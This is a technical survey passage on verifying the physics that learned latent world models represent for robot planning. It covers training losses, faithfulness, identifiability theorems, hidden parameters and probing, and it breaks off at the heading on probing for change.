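# Verifying the physics inside learned world models for robot control

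## What a latent world model is, and what it means for one to be accurate

In robotics, a world model is a learned model that predicts how a robot's surroundings will change when the robot takes a given action. The robot can use it to simulate a movement before making it. Many recent world models work in a compressed space. A neural network called the encoder turns camera images into a vector of numbers called the latent state. A second network, called the latent dynamics model or predictor, computes the next latent state from the current one and an action.

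Robots plan this way because the true physical state is rarely available outside simulation, as *Toward Unified Robot Learning* (Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues, 2026) points out. A robot therefore has to act on its history of observations or on a learned summary of it. An engineer who writes a model by hand includes mass and friction as named terms and can check each against a measurement, but a learned latent state has no such named terms. Training adjusts the networks until their predictions fit the recordings, and anyone who wants to know whether the model has learned the physics correctly has to test it afterwards.

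### A puck with hidden mass and drag

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, built a small simulated world in which the difficulty is easy to see. A robot finger pushes an object, call it a puck, around a flat arena. Every puck looks the same, but its mass m, drag coefficient γ and contact stiffness k change from one episode to the next. Its velocity v obeys

m · dv/dt = f_c − γ·m·v + f_w

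where f_w is the force from a wall and f_c the force from the finger, which grows with the overlap d between finger and puck as k·d^(3/2).

Mass determines how much speed the puck gains from a given push. Stiffness sets the height and duration of the peak in contact force but hardly changes where the puck goes. Drag governs the glide after the finger lets go, when the speed falls as e^(−γt), where γ is the drag, regardless of mass. If two pucks leave the finger at 20 centimetres per second, one with a drag of 1 per second glides 20 centimetres and one with a drag of 2 per second glides 10, although their pictures at the moment of release are identical.

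A single image doesn't show mass, drag or even speed. A model can only infer them from what happens over time, so the latent state for a moving puck has to include the model's memory of earlier frames.

### The control loop

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a typical loop for a robot whose goal is a picture. Applied to the puck, with a photograph of the puck resting on a mark as the goal, it runs like this:

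1. The encoder turns the current camera image into a latent state z₁ and the goal photograph into a latent state z_g.
2. The planner draws many candidate sequences of finger forces at random.
3. For each candidate, the predictor computes ẑ₂ from z₁ and the first force, ẑ₃ from ẑ₂ and the second force, and so on up to a horizon H. This chain of predictions is a rollout.
4. The planner scores each candidate by the squared distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖², keeps the best ones, and draws a new batch around them. It repeats this for several rounds (the cross-entropy method).
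5. The robot carries out only the start of the winning sequence, takes a new picture, and plans again.

Model-predictive control (MPC) means planning, acting briefly and then replanning. It exists partly because rollouts drift. Each prediction builds on the last, so errors accumulate as the horizon gets longer. Replanning corrects much of that drift, but only while the robot can still affect the outcome. If the model has the drag wrong and the finger has already released the puck, the puck may slide out of reach before the robot can act on a new plan.

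The planner compares vectors, and no part of the loop measures physical distance. The robot executes whichever push the model scores best, even if an error in the model gave a bad push that score.

### Three families and their training losses

Three kinds of latent world model recur in the literature on verification. They differ mainly in the loss, the quantity that training drives down.

DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), learns to reconstruct its observations. Its latent state consists of a recurrent memory and a sampled code for the current image. One part of the loss penalizes the model when a decoder, working from the latent state, gives low probability to the actual image, the actual reward, or whether the episode continued. Another part penalizes the mismatch between the code predicted from the memory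 alone and the code the encoder produces once the image arrives. At run time, a policy network trained on rollouts inside the model picks each action directly, without searching over action sequences. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap), which introduced the successor system, Dreamer 4, acknowledges that earlier world models could not accurately predict object interactions in complex environments. A finger pushing a puck is a very simple example of an object interaction.

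Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) dropped the decoder in *TD-MPC2*. They argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is hard and does not necessarily lead to good control. Their loss adds up three errors: the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the next observation, the error in predicted reward, and the error in predicted value (the discounted sum of future rewards). The planner scores each rollout by adding its predicted rewards to the predicted value of everything beyond the horizon, then executes the first action of the best plan.

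The third family, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), predicts latent states and needs no reward at all. The loss of LeWorldModel (LeWM) has two terms:

‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖² + λ·SIGReg(Z)

The left-hand term is the prediction error in latent space, and SIGReg is a regularizer on the whole batch Z of latent states. V-JEPA 2-AC, from *V-JEPA 2* (2025), freezes a pretrained video encoder and trains only a predictor on top of it, using under 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm. Its loss is the absolute difference between predicted and encoded features, measured one step ahead and after a two-step rollout. The features of one frame form a 16 × 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, or about 360,000 in total. The predictor receives the gripper's position and orientation as input, but the loss has no term for predicting them. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the frozen encoder and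 trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of demonstrations from many robots.

A model trained to predict its own latent states can collapse. Because the encoder produces both the input and the target, it can bring the prediction error to zero by mapping every image to the same vector. In milder forms of collapse, the latent state still varies but carries little information. Each family guards against this differently. DreamerV3 is trained to reconstruct the image, which is impossible from a constant vector, and it stops compressing the latent state once that state is predictable enough. TD-MPC2 is trained to predict rewards and values as well. SIGReg projects the latent states onto random directions, 1,024 by default, and penalizes deviations from a bell curve along each one, which forces the states to spread out. V-JEPA 2-AC keeps its encoder frozen, so its targets cannot change during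 training.

The guard largely determines what information the latent state has to keep. DreamerV3 has to keep whatever is visible in the image, and TD-MPC2 has to keep whatever affects reward. SIGReg requires the latent states to be spread out, regardless of what that spread encodes. None of these losses has a term for mass, drag or velocity, a point Tan and colleagues make about latent world models in general. The latent state represents drag only if doing so lowers some other error. Representing drag correctly does help a model predict the next moments of a glide, but how strongly training favors this depends on how many glides the recordings contain. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem by adding a loss term that ties the latent states to the robot's actual configuration and motion.

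### Faithfulness: keeping the whole state

What would it mean for such a model to be accurate? Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, give a definition that does not depend on any task. Let s be the true state. For the puck, that is the position and velocity of finger and puck, together with m, γ and k. Let f be the true dynamics, so that f(s, a) is the state that follows s under action a. Let r be the map from true state to latent state, that is, observing the scene and encoding the observations. And let f̂ be the learned predictor. The model is faithful if

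- f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and every action a, and
- r is injective, meaning that two different states never share a latent state.

The equation compares two ways to get the latent vector for the scene after a push. One is to push the real puck and encode what the camera records. The other is to encode the scene before the push and have the predictor compute the vector for the scene afterward. In a faithful model, both give the same vector for every puck and every push, including pushes that nobody recorded. A model that stored each puck's drag but predicted that all pucks glide at the average rate would fail this test.

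The definition requires injectivity because the equation alone is too easy to satisfy. A collapsed encoder, which maps every state to one constant vector, satisfies it perfectly when the predictor returns that constant. A less extreme example is a latent state that holds only the puck's drag coefficient. Drag does not change during an episode, so the rule "the next latent state equals this one" is exactly right at every step, but the latent state is useless for planning because it omits the puck's position.

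A faithful latent state need not store each physical quantity as a separate number. If we apply any invertible function to the latent state and adjust the predictor to match, the model is just as faithful as before. A planner can still use the transformed state if it does so consistently, but the transformation can make a quantity such as mass harder to find. This freedom raises the question of identifiability, which is whether the data and the training objective determine the true state at all, up to such a change of coordinates.

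LeWM's prediction error measures how much the two sides of the equation differ, because the encoding of the next observation is r(f(s, a)). Training can reduce this error without access to s. However, it reduces only the average over recorded states and actions, whereas the definition requires the equation to hold for every state and action. The training loss has no comparable term for injectivity, so training relies on the guard against collapse as a substitute.

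The definition is hard to apply to hidden parameters for two reasons. First, until the finger touches a resting puck, the images look the same whatever the puck's mass, so no encoder can meet the injectivity condition for mass. The best available substitute is a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible true states given the history so far. Second, injectivity either holds or fails, with no degrees in between. Latent states for a light and a heavy puck satisfy it even if they differ only in the ninth decimal place, a difference no planner could use. Researchers therefore measure the degree of violation. By such measures, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found that none of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM was faithful on three simple simulated tasks.

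### Task sufficiency: keeping only what matters

Faithfulness is arguably too strict a requirement. Suppose the finger only has to touch a stationary puck, and the episode ends at contact. Mass, drag and stiffness don't affect this task, so a latent state that doesn't distinguish pucks by these properties still contains everything the robot needs.

Reinforcement-learning theory defines this kind of lumping exactly, as a homomorphism between Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP is a set of states and actions with transition probabilities and rewards. Ravindran and Barto define an MDP homomorphism as a map from one MDP onto another, possibly much smaller, that preserves rewards and transitions; *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) restates their definition. The optimal values in the two MDPs then agree, so one can solve the smaller MDP and carry its best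 policy back to the larger one. In *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms* (2020), van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues proved that, for deterministic MDPs, a learned model meets this definition when their training loss falls to zero. Like faithfulness, a homomorphism requires both routes to agree, but it also requires rewards to carry over and does not require injectivity.

Value equivalence is an even looser standard. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bases it on the Bellman update, which a planner uses to compute a state's value as the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, if they produce the same Bellman updates for all of them. A model can therefore be wrong about where the puck goes and still be value equivalent to the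 real environment, as long as its errors don't change those updates.

The practical argument is that a network has limited capacity, so the more it uses to represent the grain of the table, the less it has left for the puck. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites earlier work showing that, at equal capacity, models learned for value equivalence can outperform conventionally trained ones. Kim's conceptual preprint, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026), argues more generally that a latent state is good when it keeps what its role requires, and that keeping more can hurt. Kim classifies TD-MPC2 as a value-equivalence model. That is roughly right, although TD-MPC2's loss also contains the latent-prediction term, which encourages agreement between the two routes.

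The task standard covers only what somebody has written into the task, so a model may drop whatever they leave out. Suppose a robot is rewarded for making a puck stop on a mark. Contact stiffness barely affects where the puck stops, so a model may ignore it and still be nearly perfect by the task standard. But stiffness determines how hard the robot's finger hits, which would matter if it hit somebody's hand instead of the puck. A model that only predicts images may ignore stiffness too, because it barely shows in them. This is an instance of Kim's proposition that a state good enough for predicting observations can lack distinctions that matter for control.

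The force limit should have been part of the task. Once it is in the reward, or in the set of functions for which value equivalence must hold, a task-sufficient model has to keep stiffness too. Faithfulness also depends somewhat on the task, because it requires a list of what counts as the state. That list has three entries for a simulated pendulum, but nobody can complete it for a kitchen. The two standards therefore differ less in principle than in who decides what the model must represent, and when.

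Task sufficiency is enough for a robot that repeats one job on known parts, provided the reward includes every limit that matters. If testing shows that drag is missing from that robot's latent state, the omission may not be a fault. LeWM and V-JEPA 2-AC, however, are meant to work with any goal image a user supplies. Their developers can't know in advance which quantities will matter, so these models need a latent state that captures something close to the full physical state. A model reused as a safety check also needs more than task sufficiency, because it must keep every quantity that enters the safety limit, even those that don't affect task success.

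### Three questions under one word

"Verifying" a world model may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

People who ask whether a latent world model is accurate may be asking whether the latent state contains a physical parameter, such as a puck's drag, in a recoverable form. That depends on the encoder and the model's memory. Or they may be asking whether the predictor evolves the latent state correctly, so that a puck with twice the drag also glides half as far in the rollout. The answers can differ. Tan and colleagues write that a forecast can ignore a parameter that a simple readout recovers from the latent state, and can also depend on one that no linear readout finds.

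Or they may want to know whether the controlled robot is safe. That depends on the model and on much else, including the planner's objective, the delay between camera image and motion, and what the robot does when the camera fails. With a hard cap on the finger's force and speed, the robot may be safe enough around people even if its model doesn't represent drag. An accurate model doesn't provide this protection by itself, because a planner that uses it to reach the mark as fast as possible will hit the puck as hard as its objective allows.

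## Why accurate prediction does not determine the latent physics

A latent world model can predict its own latent states perfectly even if none of its numbers is a position, a speed or a drag coefficient. The reason is the freedom to change coordinates that every faithful model has. For a model with state-to-latent map r and predictor f̂ and an invertible function T, the equally faithful second model encodes a scene as T(r(s)) and predicts by undoing T, applying f̂ and redoing T:

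f̂_new(z, a) = T(f̂(T⁻¹(z), a))

A gliding puck makes this concrete. Let p be its position in centimetres and v its speed in centimetres per second. With a drag of about 1 per second and a prediction every tenth of a second, the motion is roughly

p' = p + 0.1v and v' = 0.9v.

A second model might store u = p + v and w = p − v instead. The same motion then reads

u' = u and w' = 0.1u + 0.9w.

The two models make identical forecasts, but the second has no coordinate for speed. Its coordinate u is the position where the puck will come to rest, so u stays constant during the glide.

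Additional loss terms rule out only some choices of T. A decoder that reconstructs images can undo T, and so can the networks that predict reward and value. LeWM's regularizer, SIGReg, excludes any T that changes the Gaussian distribution of the latent states, but it allows every rotation and some severe distortions. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, tried a distortion that turns each point about the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. This winds the latent states into a spiral but leaves their distribution unchanged.

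### The classical impossibility result

Statisticians call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. The survey *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates a non-identifiable model with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so even unlimited tosses cannot determine μ and σ separately.

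Most of the theory grew out of independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover independent source variables from data produced by an unknown mixing function. If the mixing is linear and the sources are Gaussian with equal variance, their joint probability density depends only on the distance from the center, so every rotation of the sources fits the data equally well. Non-Gaussian sources break that symmetry, and linear ICA can recover them up to order and scale.

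If the mixing is nonlinear, having non-Gaussian sources is no longer enough to recover them. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that infinitely many solutions fit the data and that these solutions are not trivially related, as *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) recounts. A camera is a very nonlinear mixing function, so an encoder trained on shuffled, unrelated images is not guaranteed to recover the physical state, however many images there are.

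Robots record sequences, however, and the order of the frames carries information. *Identifying latent state transition in non-linear dynamical systems* (2024) reviews work from 2016 onward in which the correlation between successive values, or a change in their distribution over time, makes the sources identifiable again. This work requires assumptions about the sources and the mixing function. The results for world models also require such assumptions, and their usefulness to a roboticist depends mostly on them.

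### Recovering the state up to a rotation

Klindt and colleagues proved the first such result for JEPAs. They studied LeJEPA, the training recipe that LeWM extends to actions. LeJEPA has no predictor and no actions. It pulls the encodings of two successive observations together while SIGReg keeps the latent states in a bell curve. The world in the theorem has a Gaussian state z with independent components of unit variance, which evolves as

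z' = ρz + √(1 − ρ²)·η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between successive states. The encoder sees z only through an unknown nonlinear observation map g. Under these conditions, every encoder that reaches the lowest possible loss outputs Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The proof compares straight coordinates with bent ones. Write one latent number as a function of the true state and split it into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with shares of variance w₁, w₂, w₃, … that add up to 1. The correlation between its successive values is then

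w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

If ρ is 0.9, the linear part contributes with a factor of 0.9, the quadratic part with 0.81 and the cubic part with 0.729. Any nonlinearity in the encoder makes the latent value harder to predict, so the best encoder is linear. Because its output must be Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, the linear map can only be a rotation.

A leftover rotation leaves distances unchanged, so a planner of the LeWM type ranks candidate pushes exactly as it would in the true coordinates. Klindt and colleagues prove this more generally for cost functions that do not change under rotation.

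They also prove that, among worlds with independent state variables, a distribution that stays the same over time, and additive noise, the guarantee holds only for Gaussian states. Linear ICA, by contrast, cannot separate Gaussian sources, because it aims to remove the rotation that this theorem allows.

Their test on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, shows how much the Gaussian assumption matters. They trained the same kind of encoder on two sets of rendered images. In the first set, the pairs of joint angles came from the Gaussian process above, and a linear function of the true angles explained 95% of the variance of the latent states at ρ = 0.99 and 67% at ρ = 0.3. In the second set, the pairs came from 10,000 episodes of an arm controlled by a trained policy, and a linear function explained at most 50%, whatever the spacing between the two frames.

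The second encoder retained some information about the angles. With frames eight steps apart, a linear readout in the opposite direction, from latent state to angle, still reached an R² of 0.80 for one joint and 0.78 for the other. With adjacent frames, it reached 0.71 for the first joint and about zero for the second. The comparison does not isolate the Gaussian assumption because, as Klindt and colleagues note, the policy data also had angles that wrap around at the joint limits and correlations that differed between the two joints. The test does establish that the same arm, camera and training recipe can satisfy or violate the theorem's assumptions depending on how someone moves the arm. Klindt and colleagues therefore recommend collecting training data through exploration that resembles a random walk in all directions, but robot demonstrations rarely move the arm this way.

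### Recovering the effect of actions

A robot needs more than the state. It needs to know how the state responds to what it does. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, put actions into the theory. In their world,

z' = Az + Ba + ξ,

where a is the action, the matrices A and B hold the physics, and ξ is Gaussian noise. The recordings come from a behavior policy, which is the rule, possibly a random one, by which somebody or something chose the actions while the data were collected. State and action are jointly Gaussian, the distribution of states stays the same over time with unit variance, and the observation map is invertible, so each image contains the full state. The learner trains an encoder and a predictor to minimize the squared error in latent space, with the latent states held to a Gaussian distribution.

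Two numbers determine whether the theorem applies. The representation margin measures how clearly the true coordinates stand out from bent versions of them. Let R be the covariance matrix of Az + Ba, the predictable part of the next state. Since every state variable has unit variance, the eigenvalues of R are the predictable shares of variance along different directions, each between 0 and 1. The margin is

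λ_min(R) − λ_max(R)².

Here λ_min is the share for the least predictable true direction, and λ_max² is the highest share that any purely nonlinear function of the state can reach. If the two true coordinates have shares of 0.8 and 0.7, the margin is 0.7 − 0.8² = 0.06, so both are more predictable than any purely nonlinear function. If the shares are 0.8 and 0.5, the margin is −0.14. A nonlinear function of the first coordinate might then be easier to predict than the second coordinate, and the theorem does not guarantee that the encoder will discard it.

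The action-excitation margin measures how much the actions vary when the state is fixed. It is the smallest eigenvalue of the average over states of Cov(a | z), the covariance of the actions taken in state z. If it is zero, the state completely determined the behavior policy's actions along at least one direction in action space.

Theorem 1 states that if both margins are positive, any encoder and predictor that together minimize the loss recover the state up to a single rotation Q, and the dynamics in the same rotated coordinates. The predictor then returns Q(Az + Ba) for every state and action, including actions that are rare in the recordings.

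The first half of the proof follows that of Klindt and colleagues. The best predictor for a given encoder is the conditional mean, so minimizing the loss means making the latent state as predictable as possible. When the representation margin is positive, any nonlinear part of the encoder makes the latent state less predictable, so the encoder must be a rotation. The predictor must then equal Q(Az + Ba) wherever there are data. Positive action excitation means that every combination of state and action has some probability of occurring, so a continuous predictor that is right on the data is right everywhere.

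The margin conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In simulations with four observation maps, the error shrank smoothly as the representation margin went from negative to positive, with no jump at zero. The condition is still demanding, and it gets harder to meet as the world becomes more predictable. If the easiest direction to predict has a predictable share of 0.99, all the others must exceed 0.98. Many of the simulators researchers use to test world models are deterministic. Without noise, every share is 1 and the margin is exactly zero, because a sufficiently flexible predictor can forecast a bent coordinate as perfectly as a straight one.

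### A wrong model that fits the recordings

Why action excitation matters is easiest to see with a single state variable. Let z be the speed of a puck in suitable units, and let a be the push it gets. Suppose the truth is

z' = 0.8z + 0.5a,

so that an unpushed puck keeps 80% of its speed at each step, and a push adds half its strength. Suppose that whoever collected the data always braked in proportion to the speed, with a = −0.4z. Now consider a false model,

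z' = z + a,

in which there is no drag and pushes work twice as well. On the recordings, the truth gives 0.8z − 0.2z = 0.6z. The false model gives z − 0.4z = 0.6z. The two agree exactly at every recorded step, and more data of the same kind would not separate them.

A planner tries pushes that differ from those in the recordings. At z = 1 and a = 1, the true next speed is 1.3, but the false model predicts 2.0. With no push, the real puck slows from 1 to 0.8 in one step, while the false model predicts that it stays at 1 forever. A developer who checked this model only on held-out recordings would find no error, although the model has no drag. Any coefficients A and B with A − 0.4B = 0.6 fit the recordings equally well. Zhang and colleagues state more generally that if the actions are a fixed linear function Kz of the state, the data determine only A + BK.

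Adding a little randomness to the actions removes the tie in principle. Suppose the operator adds a random component with standard deviation σ to each push, so that a = −0.4z + ση, where η has unit variance. The action-excitation margin is then σ², which is positive, and Theorem 1 applies. But when σ is small, the false model predicts almost as well as the true one. Their predictions differ by 0.5ση, a mean squared difference of 0.25σ², which is 0.0025 for σ = 0.1. If z has unit variance, as the theorem assumes, the lowest achievable loss is 0.6375, and the false model reaches 0.6400. On pushes whose random component has a standard deviation of 1, the false model's mean squared error relative to the true model is 0.25, a hundred times larger than at σ = 0.1.

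Theorem 3 of Zhang and colleagues shows that for every d > 0, there is a continuous predictor whose excess error is d on the behavior policy's own actions and d/σ² on actions that have the same mean in each state but unit variance around it. The second error is 100 times the first when σ = 0.1 and 4 times the first when σ = 0.5.

The theorem describes an attainable case and does not bound the error of every model. A trained network with excess error d might make its mistakes elsewhere, for instance in how the state evolves by itself, and do much better on new actions than d/σ² would imply. It might also do worse, because a nonlinear predictor can be badly wrong about an extreme push that almost never occurs in the recordings while barely increasing its training error. Theorem 3 rules out inferring a small error on other actions from a small error on recorded ones. A planner depends on that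 inference because it compares pushes that the recordings may not contain.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect in small simulated systems by varying σ while keeping the overall distribution of actions the same. With σ = 0, the models predicted the outcomes of the recorded actions accurately but those of other actions badly. When a planner used such a model to choose among a fixed set of action sequences, the chosen sequence could end far from where the model predicted. As σ grew, this planning error almost disappeared.

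Keeping the overall distribution fixed was a good control because it shows why a histogram of the actions in a dataset is not a useful check. A skilled teleoperator may use the robot's full range of motion and still do nearly the same thing every time the scene looks the same. A better check is to predict the actions from the latent state and examine the remaining variation. This can still mislead if the operator reacted to something the latent state omits, such as the sound of the puck slipping, because the remaining variation then looks like exploration but is not independent of the physics.

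### Recovering individual quantities

A rotation does not impair a planner that measures distances, but it matters to anyone who wants to inspect or change one quantity. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt et al., 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife beside it. If one latent number mixes the positions of the cup and the knife, a correction meant for the cup also shifts the knife. A monitor meant to track a single quantity has the same problem.

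*I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) proves a component-wise result, in which each latent number is an invertible function of exactly one true state variable. The result allows nonlinear dynamics and a non-Gaussian state, but it assumes independent noise in each variable, a smooth and invertible observation map, and sufficiently varied actions. For d state variables, there must be 2d + 1 actions whose effects differ enough. A puck moving in a plane has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity, so nine actions are required. The effects differ enough when a particular 2d × 2d matrix is invertible. Its entries are the changes, from one baseline action to each of the 2d others, in the slope and curvature of the log-probability of each variable's next value.

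With Gaussian noise, the condition can hold only if actions change the variance of the outcome as well as its mean. The curvature depends only on the variance, so if actions shift only the mean, half the rows of the matrix are zero and it cannot be invertible. The linear world of Zhang and colleagues has constant noise, so it never meets the condition, however varied the actions are. Fast pushes may well have less certain results than slow ones, but we can't assume that actions affect the uncertainty of every variable.

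In simulation, Liu and colleagues scored recovery by matching each true variable to one latent number and averaging the correlations. The score rose from 0.86 with five distinct actions to 0.96 with fifty. It fell to 0.53 when they removed so many observed coordinates that the observation no longer determined the state. They also trained PLDM, an existing JEPA-style model, on a visual control task called OGB. Its latent vector contained nearly all the information about the joint state, which a nonlinear decoder recovered with an R² of 0.989, but the component-wise score was only 0.485 because individual latent numbers did not each correspond to one variable.

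Zheng and colleagues need no variation in the actions. They start from a latent state that is already correct up to a rotation and search for the rotation that makes the observed variables depend on as few latent numbers as possible. They prove that this recovers the individual latent variables up to sign and order if no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed variables and their effects do not cancel. Cup and knife can meet these conditions, but mass and drag do not if each observation is a single image, because neither affects the image.

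### Physics that the camera does not show

All these theorems assume that the observation contains the state. It often does not contain hidden parameters, so two systems can look alike until something touches them. *Physically Viable World Models* (Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues, 2026) presents simulated scenes built around such pairs. In one, a ball rolls down a ramp into a cup of liquid. Solid balls of the same size roll down a ramp at the same rate whatever their material, so a painted wooden ball and a painted steel ball give the same video up to the moment of impact. The steel ball transfers far more momentum and may tip the cup over. Other scenes vary whether a tower's blocks are wood or steel, or whether the liquid a robot pours is as thin as water or as thick as honey. The robot has to keep the glass tilted for longer to transfer half a glass of the thick liquid.

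More video of balls that roll and never hit anything would not help determine the latent physics, because the training objective scores two systems equally if they produce the same frames. Thorpe and colleagues therefore call the failure structural. Recordings that include actions reduce the ambiguity, but only for the kinds of action and contact they cover.

Their test of V-JEPA 2-AC shows what this can look like in control. The model planned how a Franka arm should push a freestanding wall, and a physics engine then executed the plan. The right push depends on the wall's density and friction and on the height of contact, which affects whether the wall slides or tips. With a high contact point, the plan captured the rough course of the interaction but did not reliably reproduce the reference outcome. When the wall was treated as concrete, the plan did not reliably adapt to the material.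 The evidence is a few rendered rollouts rather than success rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but gives little indication of how often. Part of the failure may also lie with the planner, which searched for a latent state resembling the goal image and had no term for force or feasibility.

A robot can sometimes resolve the ambiguity by acting. In the pouring scene, Thorpe and colleagues had the robot make a fixed test pour. They then searched for the viscosity whose simulated pour best matched the observed fill, residue and spillage, and used that value to plan the real pour.

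Acting is not always enough. Suppose the finger pushing the puck follows a fixed path regardless of the resistance it meets. Dividing the puck's equation of motion by its mass gives, away from the walls,

dv/dt = (k/m)·d^(3/2) − γv,

with stiffness k, overlap d and drag γ as before. Only the ratio k/m appears, as only μ/σ did for the simulated coin. A puck with twice the mass and twice the stiffness moves in exactly the same way under every such push, although the finger presses on it twice as hard. No video can separate the two pucks, but a force sensor in the finger can.

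### How contact breaks the assumptions

The theorems assume infinite data and a loss at its exact minimum. Klindt et al. and Zhang et al. also show that the guarantees weaken gradually if the loss is slightly above its minimum. In Zhang et al.'s version, the permitted error grows as the representation margin shrinks. Neither result establishes how many hours of recordings are enough or whether training will get close to the minimum.

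Contact is a more basic problem for the linear Gaussian theory. The force between finger and puck is zero until they touch and then rises steeply, so no single pair of matrices A and B describes both regimes. The contact force is also not Gaussian, because it is exactly zero most of the time. The positions of finger and puck are not independent, since neither can pass through the other. The finger or the robot's arm may also hide the puck from the camera at the moment of contact, when the image would be most informative.

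Contact also changes what counts as action excitation. In the linear model, B is the same everywhere, so varied actions are equally informative in every state. But recordings of a real finger moving randomly in free air, however long, contain no information about the puck's mass. The actions have to vary while the finger is touching the puck. Average variation over the whole dataset can look sufficient even if hardly any of the variation occurred during contact.

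Quantities that stay constant during an episode, such as mass, drag and stiffness, fall outside the theorems for a further reason. A constant is perfectly predictable, so its predictable share is 1 and the representation margin of Zhang and colleagues cannot be positive. Any function of drag is also constant, so representing drag itself does not give a lower loss than representing a distorted version. The component-wise theorem of Liu and colleagues requires actions to change how each variable evolves, but pushing a puck does not change its mass. Treating several frames as one observation can reveal speed, and sometimes drag, but constant quantities still fail both conditions.

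A trained model may still get the physics right, because the main conditions are sufficient ones and networks may do better than the theory guarantees. Tan and colleagues, for instance, measured how well latent states recover mass, drag and stiffness. Networks can also do worse. In tests that included artificially scrambled state inputs, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found unfaithful models on tasks as simple as a pendulum. They suggest that those tasks may not meet the theorems' assumptions, or that the numerical implementations may not match the theory. Nobody can yet check most of these assumptions for a real robot's recordings, so developers have to measure what a particular model has learned.

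## Reading physical quantities out of the latent state with probes

A probe is a small model trained to predict a known physical quantity, such as a puck's position, from the latent states of a frozen world model. If the probe predicts well on recordings it has not seen, the latent state contains information about that quantity, but this does not test the world model's predictor.

### The procedure

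A developer who wants to probe a model for the position and drag of a puck would proceed as follows:

1. Freeze the encoder, so that probing cannot change the latent states.
2. Run the encoder on recorded episodes and store each latent state z with the true value y at that moment. In simulation, y comes from the simulator. On a real robot, it comes from motion capture or another instrument.
3. Divide the recordings into training, validation and test sets by episode, so that no episode appears in two sets.
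4. Fit a ridge regression, which finds the weights w and offset b that minimize Σ(y − w·z − b)² + α‖w‖². The penalty α keeps the weights small, and the validation set determines how large it should be.
5. Fit a small neural network, usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), to the same data.
6. Measure the error of both probes on the test episodes.

Splitting by episode matters because neighboring frames are nearly identical, so a random split of single frames would put near-copies of the training frames into the test set. The problem is worse for quantities that stay constant during an episode, because every frame in the episode then has the same label. A flexible probe could identify an episode from the puck's path and output the drag memorized for it, scoring well even if the latent state contained nothing about friction. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-JEPA*, split their 20,000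 observations per task by trajectory to avoid this.

### Linear and nonlinear readout

Maes and colleagues probed LeWM on Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block into a target pose. They compared it with PLDM, the earlier JEPA-style model, and with DINO-WM, which trains only a predictor and uses DINOv2, a frozen general-purpose network trained on about 124 million images, as its encoder. The table gives the correlation r between the probes' predictions and the true values.

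| Quantity | Probe | DINO-WM | PLDM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc position | linear | 0.977 | 0.955 | 0.974 |
| Disc position | MLP | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Block position | linear | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| Block position | MLP | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Block angle | linear | 0.979 | 0.745 | 0.902 |
| Block angle | MLP | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.990 |

If a probe's predictions have no scale or offset error, r² equals R², the share of variance that the probe explains. On that assumption, the linear probe explains 0.81 of the variance in LeWM's block angle, and the MLP explains 0.98. But a probe's predictions can correlate strongly with the true values and still be far off. The linear probe for disc position has a correlation of 0.977 on DINO-WM's features, yet its mean squared error is 1.888, against 0.052 for LeWM. Most errors in the same results are consistent with quantities rescaled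 to a variance of 1. If disc position was rescaled this way too, an error of 1.888 is worse than always guessing the mean, which would give an error of 1.

The gap in accuracy between the linear and MLP probes indicates how the latent state stores a quantity. A linear probe can recover the quantity only if some weighted sum of the latent numbers tracks it. An MLP probe can also recover it when the encoding is nonlinear, as in the spiral that SIGReg permits. Under the assumptions of the theorem by Klindt and colleagues, an encoder recovers the state up to a rotation, so a linear probe should predict every state variable exactly. A large gap therefore suggests that the encoder has not reached that solution.

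The gap can also come from the label. A block turned by 359 degrees looks almost the same as one turned by 1 degree, but their labels differ by 358, and no smooth function of the image fits both. *Sub-JEPA* (Zhao, Nie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that rotation is inherently nonlinear, and that the model's regularizer makes rotation harder to read linearly by spreading it over separate subspaces. On Push-T, the linear probe's correlation for the block angle was slightly lower for Sub-JEPA than for LeWM (0.884 against 0.902), and the difference disappeared with an MLP probe. Probing for the sine and cosine of the angle would remove the jump in the labels, so any remaining gap would be better evidence about the latent state.

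How much a gap matters depends on what uses the latent state. The predictor is a large neural network, so it may work well even with curved coordinates. A planner of the LeWM type is more vulnerable because it measures straight-line distances between latent states.

### Probing for change

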